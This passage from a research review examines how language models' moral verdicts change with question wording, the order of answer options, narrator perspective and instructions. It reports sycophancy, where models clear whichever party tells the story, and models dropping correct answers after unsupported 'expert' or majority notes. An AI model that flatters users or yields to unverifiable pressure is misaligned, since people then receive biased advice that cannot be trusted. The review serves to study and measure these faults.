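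A companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covered 23 models and 39,975 decisions. It scored each model by the gap between its highest and lowest rates of endorsing an action across four wordings. The gap averaged 0.52 and was 2.2 times as large for small downloadable models as for commercial ones.

That average overstates the effect of negation, because two of the four wordings also add a goal, as in "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store". Someone might react differently to that sentence because it mentions the daughter. Chance also widens the gap between the highest and lowest rates. With 30 answers per wording, a model with a 50% chance of endorsing the action under every wording would still score about 0.19 on average. But chance accounts for little of the result, since correcting for it in the 16-model audit lowered most scores by about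 0.05 or less.

### Separating the stance from the bias

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested what makes a model favour one answer. Between June and August 2026, Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nearly all the dilemmas came word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Some models ran at several levels of reasoning, making 23 configurations in total. The experiment used 1.35 million prompts, each in a new conversation. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two, which were about a vet.

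In each dilemma, one course of action does the most good but causes harm or breaks a moral rule. Huang asked "Do you APPROVE" this course and, separately, "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let *p*<sub>+</sub> be the share of answers that endorse the course when endorsing it means saying yes, and *p*<sub>−</sub> the share when endorsing it means saying no. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where *z* is the stance and *b* is the bias. For example, suppose a model says yes to "approve?" 20% of the time and no to "oppose?" 90% of the time. It has endorsed the course in 20% of answers to one question and 90% of answers to the other, so

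$$z = 0.20 + 0.90 - 1 = 0.10, \qquad b = 0.20 - 0.90 = -0.70.$$

The stance runs from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour), so 0.10 is a slight leaning in favour. The bias of −0.70 is a strong tendency to answer "no". Across both questions, the share of "no" answers is (1 − *b*)/2, here 85%. A researcher who asked only "approve?" would report that the model rejects the course 80% of the time, and one who asked only "oppose?" would report that it supports the course 90% of the time.

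The method works because a bias towards "no" lowers *p*<sub>+</sub> and raises *p*<sub>−</sub>, so it cancels out of the sum if it moves both by the same amount. A real preference for the course of action raises both, so it cancels out of the difference.

Huang argues that indifference does not explain why models say no to both questions. Approving and opposing are not exact opposites, so someone with no strong view could honestly answer no to each. But when models could answer in their own words, 97.5% of the replies clearly chose one course. The bias towards the word "no" also collapsed when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", although the question still asked about approving or opposing. Finally, two models were close to undecided on almost every dilemma, but one had a strong bias towards "no" (−0.70) and the other had almost none (−0.03). If indifference were the cause, both should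 have shown the bias.

### The word and its position

A prompt that ends "answer ONLY with yes or no" puts "no" last, so a model that favours the last option will look like one that favours "no". Huang therefore also used "no or yes". If *d*<sub>yf</sub> is the bias when "yes" comes first and *d*<sub>nf</sub> the bias when "no" comes first, then

$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} + d_{\text{nf}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} - d_{\text{nf}}).$$

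Adding the two gives back *d*<sub>yf</sub>, the figure that an ordinary test with "yes" first would report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the experiment, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position, where a negative figure means a pull towards the last option. When "yes" came first, both pulls favoured "no", and the model answered "no" more than 95% of the time. When "no" came first, the pulls opposed each other and the bias shrank to −0.49, but the model still answered "no" about three quarters of the time. Varying the order of the options would therefore remove less than a quarter of the bias. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of −0.74, which split more evenly, with −0.40 from the word and −0.33 from the position.

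The Sonnet 4.5 figures are uncertain because only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of answers (43%) were complete. Each set needed four readable answers, one for each combination of question and order. If the model tended to give unreadable answers on particular dilemmas, the true figures could differ.

### A preference for affirming

Huang had models reply with a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, to separate the word "yes" from its meaning, which changing the order of the options can't do. Varying which letter means yes, which option comes first, and whether the question says "approve" or "oppose" gives eight versions of each question (2 × 2 × 2). Whatever its moral view, a consistent model should choose the letter for yes in half of the versions, because a model that says it approves of a course of action should also say it doesn't oppose it.

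With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna chose the affirmative letter about 71% of the time, a bias towards affirming of +0.42 on Huang's scale from −1 to +1 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.58). It would still have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions, because its overall bias with "yes" and "no" was only −0.08 and its word bias −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. The bias towards affirming also appeared when numbers, symbols or other labels replaced the letters. Across 15 combinations of labels and reasoning level, it ranged from +0.16 to +0.42 and was always statistically distinguishable from zero. Sonnet 4.5, which had a strong bias towards the word "no", showed no clear preference for affirming or denying.

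Huang concludes that a test with reversed questions can miss a large bias. But a general preference for affirming should also appear when the model answers in ordinary words, since it would say yes to both "approve?" and "oppose?", unless something cancelled the preference, such as an equally strong bias against the word "yes". If nothing cancels it, the preference may arise only when the model must translate its answer into a code.

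A further test suggests that the preference is not a general trait. Huang asked two full questions about opposite actions, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping one verb. Luna's preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero. With the other two sets of labels, it fell from +0.39 to +0.13 and from +0.38 to +0.07. The paper's abstract gives the +0.42 without this qualification, which appears only in the supplement.

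All three models leaned more towards "no" in the same test, where the questions resembled those in the 2025 experiments. Luna, which had seemed free of the bias, went from a word bias of −0.03 to −0.29, while Haiku 4.5 went from −0.40 to −0.58 and Sonnet 4.5 from −0.70 to −0.85. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain these changes. When Huang reran identical prompts days later, Luna gave the same answer only 86% of the time, but its average stance moved by just 0.001.

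### Measuring a stance without yes or no

To check the stances, Huang also had each model rate how acceptable a course of action was, and separately how acceptable the alternative was. The questions used scales of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, put the favourable end at the top or the bottom, and asked whether the option was acceptable, was right or should happen. With two options to rate, this makes 24 versions (2 × 2 × 3 × 2). Huang converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and calculated the stance as

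$$\theta = \bar{a}_{\text{course}} - \bar{a}_{\text{alternative}}$$

where *ā* is the average rating. A model that rates the course 0.7 and the alternative 0.4 has a stance of +0.3.

Different versions of the rating question gave similar stances, with a typical spread between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration, on a scale from −1 to +1. For the yes-no questions, the equivalent spread around the average is the size of the bias *b*, because the answers to the two questions, taken separately, imply stances of *z* + *b* and *z* − *b*. In the worked example, the implied stances are −0.60 and +0.80, a spread of 0.70. For Sonnet 4.5, the spread in the ordinary yes-no test was 0.91. Ratings were therefore several times more consistent than yes-no answers from the models with the largest biases.

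In a typical configuration, chance differences between reruns accounted for about 10% of the remaining spread, and differences between versions accounted for the rest. The largest single source was the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should". These words differ slightly in meaning, so part of the spread may be legitimate.

As Huang acknowledges, the ratings could agree across versions and still be wrong. A model that rated every option near the middle of the scale would look undecided in all 24 versions, even if it would choose firmly when it had to act.

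### Why the bias disappears on easy cases

Like other disturbances, a yes-no bias is least visible on clear cases. The size of the bias *b* can't exceed 1 − |*z*|, so a model with a stance *z* of 0.9 can show a bias of at most 0.1. A test made up of clear cases will therefore show little bias in any model.

Huang tried to correct for this by estimating how the ratings relate to the yes-no answers:

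$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *m* is the amount by which the form of the question shifts the stance, and *s* is how gradually the answers change from no to yes as the stance rises. When *s* is small, even a slight leaning makes the answers almost unanimous. The table shows the formula's results for a model with a constant pull towards "no" (*m* = −0.4 and *s* = 0.3).

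| Stance from ratings (*θ*) | Endorses the course under "approve?" | Endorses the course under "oppose?" | Bias (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 79% | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 95% | −0.37 |
| 0.9 | 84% | 99% | −0.15 |

The model is equally susceptible in every row, but the visible bias is almost four times as large in the undecided case as in the case with a stance of 0.9.

This helps to explain why models with similarly small biases may not be equally robust. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little bias, with an estimated *m* of −0.03 (interval −0.12 to 0.09). This is good evidence that it resists the bias, though the interval does not rule out a moderate effect. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so its small bias is much weaker evidence of how it would answer harder ones. Claude Opus 5 at maximum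 reasoning had an *s* of only 0.03, so even slight leanings produced near-unanimous answers, which made a shift hard to detect.

The formula fits existing data better than it predicts new cases. Huang estimated *m* and *s* for Haiku 4.5, used them to predict its biases on ten new dilemmas, and recorded the predictions before looking at the yes-no answers. The average predictions were close for both the word bias (−0.44 predicted, −0.49 observed) and the position bias (−0.37 predicted, −0.32 observed). But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For the position bias, assuming that the old average would hold was more accurate than using the formula. It is therefore safer to treat *m* and *s* as a summary of the cases tested than as fixed properties of a model.

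### Letting models answer in their own words

Huang also asked models to answer without yes, no or a letter, by stating what they would do. Other language models classified each reply as choosing the cost-benefit course, choosing the alternative or making no clear commitment. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies and disagreed only about whether a reply had committed to a choice.

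The people who sorted replies for van Nuenen and Sachdeva agreed far less often, probably because they had to choose among five verdicts rather than two courses of action. Two language models could still make the same mistake, so Huang checked 120 of the hardest replies without seeing the classifications. When Huang and a classifier both found a clear choice in a reply, they agreed on which choice it was in all but one case, and Huang changed that judgment on a second reading.

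Within each of the 21 configurations tested this way, Huang compared the free-text choices with the ratings across dilemmas. The typical correlation was 0.87, the same as between the free-text choices and the stances from paired yes-no questions. Models tended to choose the harmful course in free text in the dilemmas where they rated it more favourably. However, the correlation would still be high if a model were somewhat more willing to cause harm for the greater good whenever it wrote freely, because a shift that affected every dilemma equally would leave them in the same order.

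### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. When Sonnet 4.5 could reason before answering, its bias shrank by 0.70, from −0.91 to about −0.21. Haiku 4.5's shrank by 0.31 and Opus 5's by 0.28. Elkins and Chun found a similar improvement in Grok 4.1, whose gap between wordings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 with reasoning.

Other results were mixed. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position bias but had no clear effect on the word bias. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no overall bias without reasoning (+0.01) but leaned towards "yes" at low effort (+0.19) and high effort (+0.11). Luna's bias in the ordinary test was nearly the same at all three levels (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its bias towards affirming in the letter test fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22.

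Part of the confusion arises because models set to low effort often write no reasoning. At that setting, Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99% of its answers, Sonnet 4.6 in 97% and Luna in 61%. A study that compares low effort with no reasoning may therefore be comparing nearly identical conditions, and the researcher can't tell without checking how much reasoning the model produced.

### How this changes the original result

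Cheung and colleagues described a single bias towards "no". Huang's results suggest that this can be a mix of two biases, one towards a word and one towards a position, and that the mix differs between models. Huang did not test the four models from the 2025 experiments, so the gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points in those models could come from either bias or both. Newer models also differ in which answer they favour. In the test with "approve" and "oppose", Sonnet 5 had a small bias towards "yes" (+0.07 without reasoning and +0.12 at low effort).

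The results also weaken any conclusion about a model's values based on a single yes-no question. A model that answers no to legalising assisted suicide may object to it, or may also answer no to keeping it illegal. Asking both questions and averaging the answers gives a better estimate, and so does letting the model state its decision in a sentence.

None of this helps the user with the roommate, who asks one question and gets one answer. Contradictory advice is just as harmful whether it comes from the word "no" or from that word's place at the end of the prompt. The central finding of Cheung and colleagues, that a model's advice can flip when a user reverses the question, therefore stands, and Huang's test with full questions extends it to three newer models.

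The omission bias is separate from the pull towards "no". That pull could exaggerate the bias wherever "no" means doing nothing, but Studies 2 and 3 asked questions in both directions and still found the bias. Huang measured pulls towards words, positions, labels and verdicts, but not towards inaction, so the experiment neither confirms nor undermines that finding. Huang also tested no people, so the experiment can't separate the possible causes of the human gap of 4.6 points. The gap could be a small version of the models' pull towards a word, or it could come from participants who saw a real difference between leaving a call and failing to stay on it.

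## How often does retelling the same case change the verdict?

A model that gives one verdict in 80% of runs and the opposite verdict in the other 20% will disagree with itself in 32% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if the prompt never changes. An experimenter who reworded the case and compared one new answer with one old one would then find a flip rate of 32% for a rewording that did nothing. More generally, if the model gives the first verdict with probability *p* under the old wording and *q* under the new one, the expected flip rate is

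$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) = \bigl[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\bigr] + (p-q)^2.$$

The part in square brackets is noise, the rate at which two runs of the same wording give different verdicts, averaged over the two wordings. Only (*p* − *q*)² comes from the rewording. If a rewording lowers the probability of the first verdict from 80% to 60%, the expected flip rate is 44%, of which 40 points are noise. Raw flip rates therefore overstate the effect of wording. Subtracting the noise understates it, leaving only 4 points for a 20-point shift. It is safest to run each wording many times and compare the probabilities.

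In MoralChoice (2023), one of the first tests of moral judgment to use paraphrases, Scherrer and colleagues sampled several answers to each form of a question so they could measure variation within a form separately from variation between forms. SaGE, a 2024 measure of moral consistency, compares the meanings of a model's free-text replies to paraphrases of one question. Both relied on short questions, which leave little room for retelling.

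### Nearly 3,000 disputes, retold

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied the method to 2,939 longer stories from "Am I the Asshole?". Gemini 2.5 Flash produced eleven altered versions of each post. Three were surface edits, such as deleting a minor sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the narrator, and six added a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four other models, all now outdated, then gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original.

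The researchers also changed the instructions without changing the story. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (a separate part of the prompt where developers set rules for the whole conversation), or removed the instructions so that the model saw only the post.

| Model | Split in three identical runs | Surface edits | Change of narrator | Persuasive cues | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No answer format |
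|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have no more effect than noise, because 7.5% falls within the range of the models' self-disagreement. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first column counts any split among three runs, while a flip is a new run that differs from the majority of three. A model that gave one verdict 80% of the time and another 20% of the time would score 48% on the first measure but only 26% on the second. When runs produce just two different verdicts, the second measure is always between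 a third and two thirds of the first, so the comparable noise level is about 3% to 6%. Surface edits therefore probably do change a few verdicts. In GPT-4.1, the flip rate was almost twice even the self-disagreement rate in the first column.

Changing the narrator had a much larger effect, well above the noise in every model. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but flipped when the narrator changed. Any two models agreed on 71% of posts on average, so retelling the story from another point of view changed the verdict almost as often as switching models did.

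Some flips matter less to the person asking. A change from "you are at fault" to "everyone is at fault", for example, still leaves the narrator to blame. Of the flips caused by altering the posts, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. These made up about 7% of all judgments. The share ranged from 28% of flips in GPT-4.1 to 78% in Qwen2.5.

### What else changes when the narrator does

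The first-person rewrite, which removed all references to Reddit, flipped 21.3% of verdicts. For example, it changed "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" (AITA is the forum's abbreviated name) to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The third-person rewrite, which called the narrator "the main person" and described everyone else by role, flipped 27.3%.

Some of these flips may be reasonable. A first-person post comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, so a careful reader will wonder what the other party would say. The same events told in a neutral third-person voice read more like established facts. A change of voice can therefore affect how much a reader should trust the account, unlike the narrator's Scottish accent in Demaree-Cotton's example. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites may also have altered how deliberate an action seemed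 or how close the people were. Telling the model to take every stated fact as true would remove the question of trust, and any remaining flips would be harder to defend.

The answer labels also changed. Models judged the original posts using the forum's own verdicts, such as "You're the Asshole", and the rewrites using labels such as "At fault" and "Main at fault". Someone can be at fault for a small lapse without being an asshole. The 24.3% therefore reflects the combined effects of a new narrator, new labels and a more formal style, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

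Automatic rewriting adds a further uncertainty. The two reviewers who checked 100 altered posts agreed that every one kept its core conflict. When they looked for unintended changes, however, one flagged 19 posts and the other flagged 8. They gave the same answer on 75 of the 100, so they can have flagged only one post in common. With so little agreement on which posts had unintended changes, this small audit gives limited assurance about the nearly 30,000 rewrites.

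Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that models sounded more confident about stories told in the third person. The researchers measured confidence by counting words such as "clearly" and subtracting hedges such as "perhaps". The score rose by 0.082 per 100 words, or about one more confident word or one fewer hedge in every 1,200 words. Each explanation was a single paragraph, so few users would notice.

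### When defending yourself backfires

In one post, a man describes making tea for his girlfriend, who often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. She asks for Earl Grey. He asks if she is sure and tries to nudge her towards something else, and she feels judged. He asks whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

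Gemini then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had designed this change to help the narrator, but three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic". Across all altered versions of this post, the models changed their verdict 26 times, and 24 of those changes were from clearing the narrator to blaming him.

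The same thing happened on average, but the effect was much smaller. Adding a statement of innocence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. Telling the model that other people blamed the narrator raised that share by 4.3 points, the largest effect of any cue. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious.

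Another explanation is that the edits removed evidence of remorse. The rewriting instructions required Gemini to delete any statement that contradicted the new one, and in one published example it cut "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse doesn't change whether the outburst was wrong, but it may reasonably affect how harshly someone judges the person. Other cues clearly added facts, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which is a reason to see the behaviour as a habit. The 10.8% for persuasive cues is a poor measure of framing because some of those changes of verdict may have been correct.

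### Where the flips are concentrated

Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator flipped 29.8% of the time, and those that blamed everyone flipped 50.6% of the time. Verdicts of "no one is at fault" were the least stable, at 54.0%. The order of these rates is more reliable than their values, which conflict with other figures in the paper. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the total, so these rates imply that at least 18% of all verdicts flipped, but the overall rate was 12.4%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also give a rate of 30.2% for no-fault verdicts elsewhere in the paper.

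A model's own uncertainty predicted which verdicts would flip. For 200 posts, the researchers collected 15 answers to the unaltered text and calculated the normalised entropy,

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k,$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers giving verdict *k*. It is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when all five verdicts are equally common. An 80/20 split between two verdicts gives 0.31. When the entropy rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the predicted flip rate roughly doubled, from between 15% and 25% to between 35% and 55%, depending on the model. The researchers used separate runs to calculate the entropy and the flips, so the link isn't an artefact of counting the same random answers twice.

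Retelling a case, like disturbing it in other ways, mostly changes the verdict when the case is close, so the verdict on a user's difficult case is more likely to depend on wording than the averages suggest.

### Changing the instructions

Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system message changed 22.5%. Models put all the blame on one party a little less often with the explanation first (67.2% of verdicts, against 71.0% with neither change) and more often with the instructions in the system message (78.8%). The printed prompts show that the researchers also shortened the definitions of the verdicts when they moved the instructions, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the move.

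Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions affect the verdict more than anything in the story does. This is hard to judge because they tested the two on different samples. They altered the stories in all 2,939 posts, most of which had a stable verdict against the other party, but altered the instructions for only 100 posts, chosen so that each of four verdicts was equally common. Half of those 100 were therefore cases in which everyone or no one was at fault, the two least stable kinds. Changing the narrator might have flipped far more than 24% of verdicts on the same 100 posts. The small sample also leaves a margin of about 10 points either way on figures such as GPT-4.1's 39%, though that figure is still far above the model's noise floor.

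The largest change came from removing the instructions and letting the model reply freely, which altered 55% of verdicts. However, in a check of 59 of these replies, the model that sorted them into verdicts agreed with one human reader on only 48% and with the other on 56%. It concluded far too often that a reply contained no verdict. It agreed well with both readers on whether the narrator was to blame, so the results on blame are more reliable. Across all the changes of instructions, 1,715 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 moved the other way. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% with the standard instructions to 9.2% in free replies.

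Someone who types a story into a chatbot is in the free-reply condition. A developer who tested the same model with a list of verdicts would mistakenly conclude that, in most conversations, it was willing to tell users they were wrong.

### Do reasoning models hold steadier?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four reasoning models the full sample of 1,200 original and altered posts and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%. That is well above the 12.4% for ordinary models on altered stories, but this sample over-represents unstable cases. A better comparison uses the same underlying model with and without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured sets of instructions in 69.2% of cases with reasoning and 67.8% without. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so in 61.3% of cases, and its ordinary counterpart, V3, in 58.6%. With about 1,100 posts per model, differences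 this small could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI's o3-mini did better, at 78.4% against 58.9% for GPT-4.1. Those are different models, however, so reasoning may not be the cause.

When the models checked or reconsidered a conclusion in their written reasoning under every set of instructions, their verdicts agreed in only 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when they never did so. Hard cases probably prompt both the checking and the disagreement. A long passage of "but wait" seems to indicate an unstable verdict, and a user who takes it as a sign of care would be misled.

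### A trolley result that depended on the prompt

A change of wording can also alter what researchers conclude about a whole class of models. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o. o1-mini approved of pulling the lever in 99% of its answers and of pushing the man off the footbridge in 40%, while GPT-4o approved in 42% and 0%. Himmelreich repeated the experiment with the same prompt and 1,000 requests per model. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used its successors, o3-mini and o3. He also added GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model.

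The lever result did not hold up. GPT-4o-mini approved in 99% of answers to the original prompt, so reasoning is not necessary for approval. GPT-4o approved in only 30%, but in about half of its replies it either refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich then tried seven wordings, with 100 requests for each. When the prompt described the scene, GPT-4o approved every time, whether "yes" or "no" came first. When the prompt named the problem and asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", the model approved in 99% of answers.

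Himmelreich infers that GPT-4o had a utilitarian leaning all along and that a safety response to "Should I...?" had hidden it, but his own results complicate this. The described version also used "Should I...?" and produced no refusals, so the phrase can't be the whole cause. When the prompt named the problem and used "Should you pull the lever?", 59% of GPT-4o's answers were a clear no and 38% were a yes, with almost no evasion. GPT-4o may have interpreted "you" as an AI system, for which a different answer could be appropriate. Otherwise, the "no" answers are real verdicts against pulling the lever, not refusals hiding a yes.

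The footbridge result partly held up. The table gives the percentages of yes and no answers for the four wordings. The other replies were refusals or unclear.

| Model | Original: yes / no | "No or Yes" order: yes / no | Scene described: yes / no | "Morally permissible?": yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 92 / 8 |
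| o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 / 12 | 2 / 46 | 71 / 29 | 53 / 47 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 5 / 40 | 6 / 66 | 43 / 27 | 9 / 88 |

Both reasoning models approved of pushing more often than GPT-4o did under every wording, but they clearly exceeded both ordinary models only when the prompt described the scene. Someone who tested only the "permissible" wording would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini was the most utilitarian model. Himmelreich argues that reasoning made models more consistent on the lever case, but it had no such effect in the pushing case, where o3-mini's approval ranged from 2% to 71% across wordings.

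The experiment also shows that rerunning a prompt on a single day, the usual way to measure noise, can miss later changes. GPT-4o's approval rate on the original prompt was steady throughout the first session but had fallen to 14% nine days later. OpenAI's records showed the same version of the model both times. Himmelreich suspects that the surrounding software changed. He had not recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each answer, and he recommends doing so.

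### Siding with whoever tells the story

Retelling a dispute from the other party's side raises a different problem, sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. A sycophantic model will side with whichever party is the user. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested for this with posts in which the forum had blamed the narrator. One narrator had found no bin in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. GPT-4o replied that the narrator was not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable". Across eight models, 42% of such narrators heard that they had done nothing wrong, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

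A model that disagrees with Reddit may be flattering the user, or it may simply have different standards. A later version of the paper, *ELEPHANT*, therefore added a test in which the model judges the original post and then, in a separate conversation, a version rewritten with the other party as the narrator. On average, eleven models cleared both narrators in 48% of cases.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on newer models with 1,000 pairs of posts. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the rewrite, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. Klem and Peters compared answers from the programming interfaces that researchers normally use with those from the chat websites that the public uses.

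| Model | Clears both narrators, programming interface | Clears both narrators, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Noise can't explain these gaps, because 91% of pairs got the same result all three times Klem and Peters ran the website test. For three of the models, research through the programming interface would have understated the effect the public encounters by about half. Different hidden instructions on the website seem a more likely cause of DeepSeek's reversal, although the study couldn't observe them. Klem and Peters suggest that the reversal may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but the model has the same origins through either channel.

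### Is it deference or framing?

Klem and Peters treat clearing both narrators as a contradiction, but their prompt allowed only two answers, "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole". A model that judged neither the teenager nor the mother to be at fault would have to choose "Not the Asshole" both times, and the test would count this as sycophancy. The same would happen to a model that was merely biased towards the word "not". The forum had blamed the second narrator in each pair, so a model that cleared both disagreed with the forum but did not necessarily contradict itself.

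The two posts may also describe different cases. In the mother's version, the drinks at a sports bar become "a much-needed night with my coworkers". This valence framing gives a model a reason to side with her other than her being the user. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang's five-week project from early 2026, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. When Wang used only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found a lower rate in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 (49%) than in V3 (66%), a bigger difference than van Nuenen and Sachdeva found between the same two models when they changed the instructions.

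Deference and framing can be tested separately. A deferential model favours a party because that party is asking, so its verdict should change with the user's identity even if the story stays the same. An experimenter could write one neutral account of a quarrel between two people and vary only a final line in which the user claims to be one or the other. Any change of verdict would then be due to deference. To measure framing, the experimenter would keep the user's identity fixed and vary the description.

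Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results don't fit simple deference very well. If their models had been protecting the user, removing the word "I" should have led them to blame the main person more. Instead, the models less often blamed only the main person or only the other party, and more often blamed both or neither. A statement of innocence should also have helped the narrator, but it hurt them. The free replies look much more like deference, since models rarely blamed the narrator when they had no list of verdicts to choose from. But politeness would have the same effect, as would a habit of offering practical advice when nobody has asked for a judgment.

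### Pressure from experts and majorities

A model may also defer to people other than the user. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, put notes in front of two-option questions claiming, for example, that "leading experts" had declared one option correct, or that nearly all respondents had chosen it. The notes gave no reasons. Half pointed towards the answer that the dataset counted as correct and half pointed away from it. The researchers used 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions and collected 972,000 answers from nine models. Their measure was

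$$A = \frac{\text{share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful note}}{\text{share of correct answers abandoned after a misleading note}}.$$

A model that can tell good advice from bad should score above 1 on this ratio. The researchers calculated it for each of the nine models and then averaged the results. With the strongest notes, the average was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. On the moral questions, models corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 37.1% of their correct ones, on average. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure regardless of its direction.

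That conclusion is weaker than it appears, because the models agreed with the dataset's moral answers only 50.3% of the time before they saw any note, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, although it got 84.7% of the factual questions right in the same format. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, they are also unrelated to which notes are labeled "helpful" or "misleading". The model will then follow both kinds of note equally often, so a ratio near 1 is almost guaranteed. Such low scores from a capable model may also mean that converting the moral questions into two options garbled some of them.

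How often models complied is more informative than the ratio. After a strong misleading note, GPT-4o changed 13% of its moral answers that had matched the dataset, Llama-3.1-70B changed 10%, and GPT-4o-mini changed 68%. Telling models to judge independently lowered the average rate from 37% to 16%. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised the average to 51% and GPT-4o's rate to 34%. In a sample of moral answers that had changed in this way, the reasoning usually incorporated the note. In one, a model argued that staying up late to help a boss was acceptable because it was "commonly accepted".

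Whether a model is wrong to change its verdict depends on how much evidence the note provides. A real consensus among experts would be some evidence about a factual question, and perhaps about a moral one. These notes named no experts and cited no survey, so a model that changed a firm verdict because of them was giving weight to a claim it could not check.

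## Do models respond to morally relevant context as people do?

A new fact about a case may give a model good reason to change its verdict, whereas an unsupported claim about what experts think gives it little. People judge a case differently when they have a tie to someone in it. Hao, Liu and Li (2015), in *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, asked 65 adults whether they would harm one person to save five strangers. The answers depended on whether that person was a relative, a best friend, someone they disliked, a criminal or a stranger. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, asked 423 Americans how much care, reciprocity and so on they expected between, for example, siblings or housemates. These expectations predicted quite precisely how wrong another 1,320 people would judge an act to be within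 a given relationship.

A model that has learned how people respond to moral context should change its verdict in the same cases as they do. The average shift across cases can't show whether it does. Suppose a family tie raises people's approval of breaking a rule by 30 points in a kidnapping case and not at all in a tax case, while it raises a model's approval by 30 points in the tax case and not at all in the kidnapping case. Both shift by 15 points on average, but the model has not learned when family ties matter to people.

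Context is a sharper test than framing because a model passes only if its verdicts shift in roughly the same cases as people's do. Random noise would shift verdicts in both directions and general leniency would shift them all the same way, so neither would produce that pattern.

### Three changes to one dilemma

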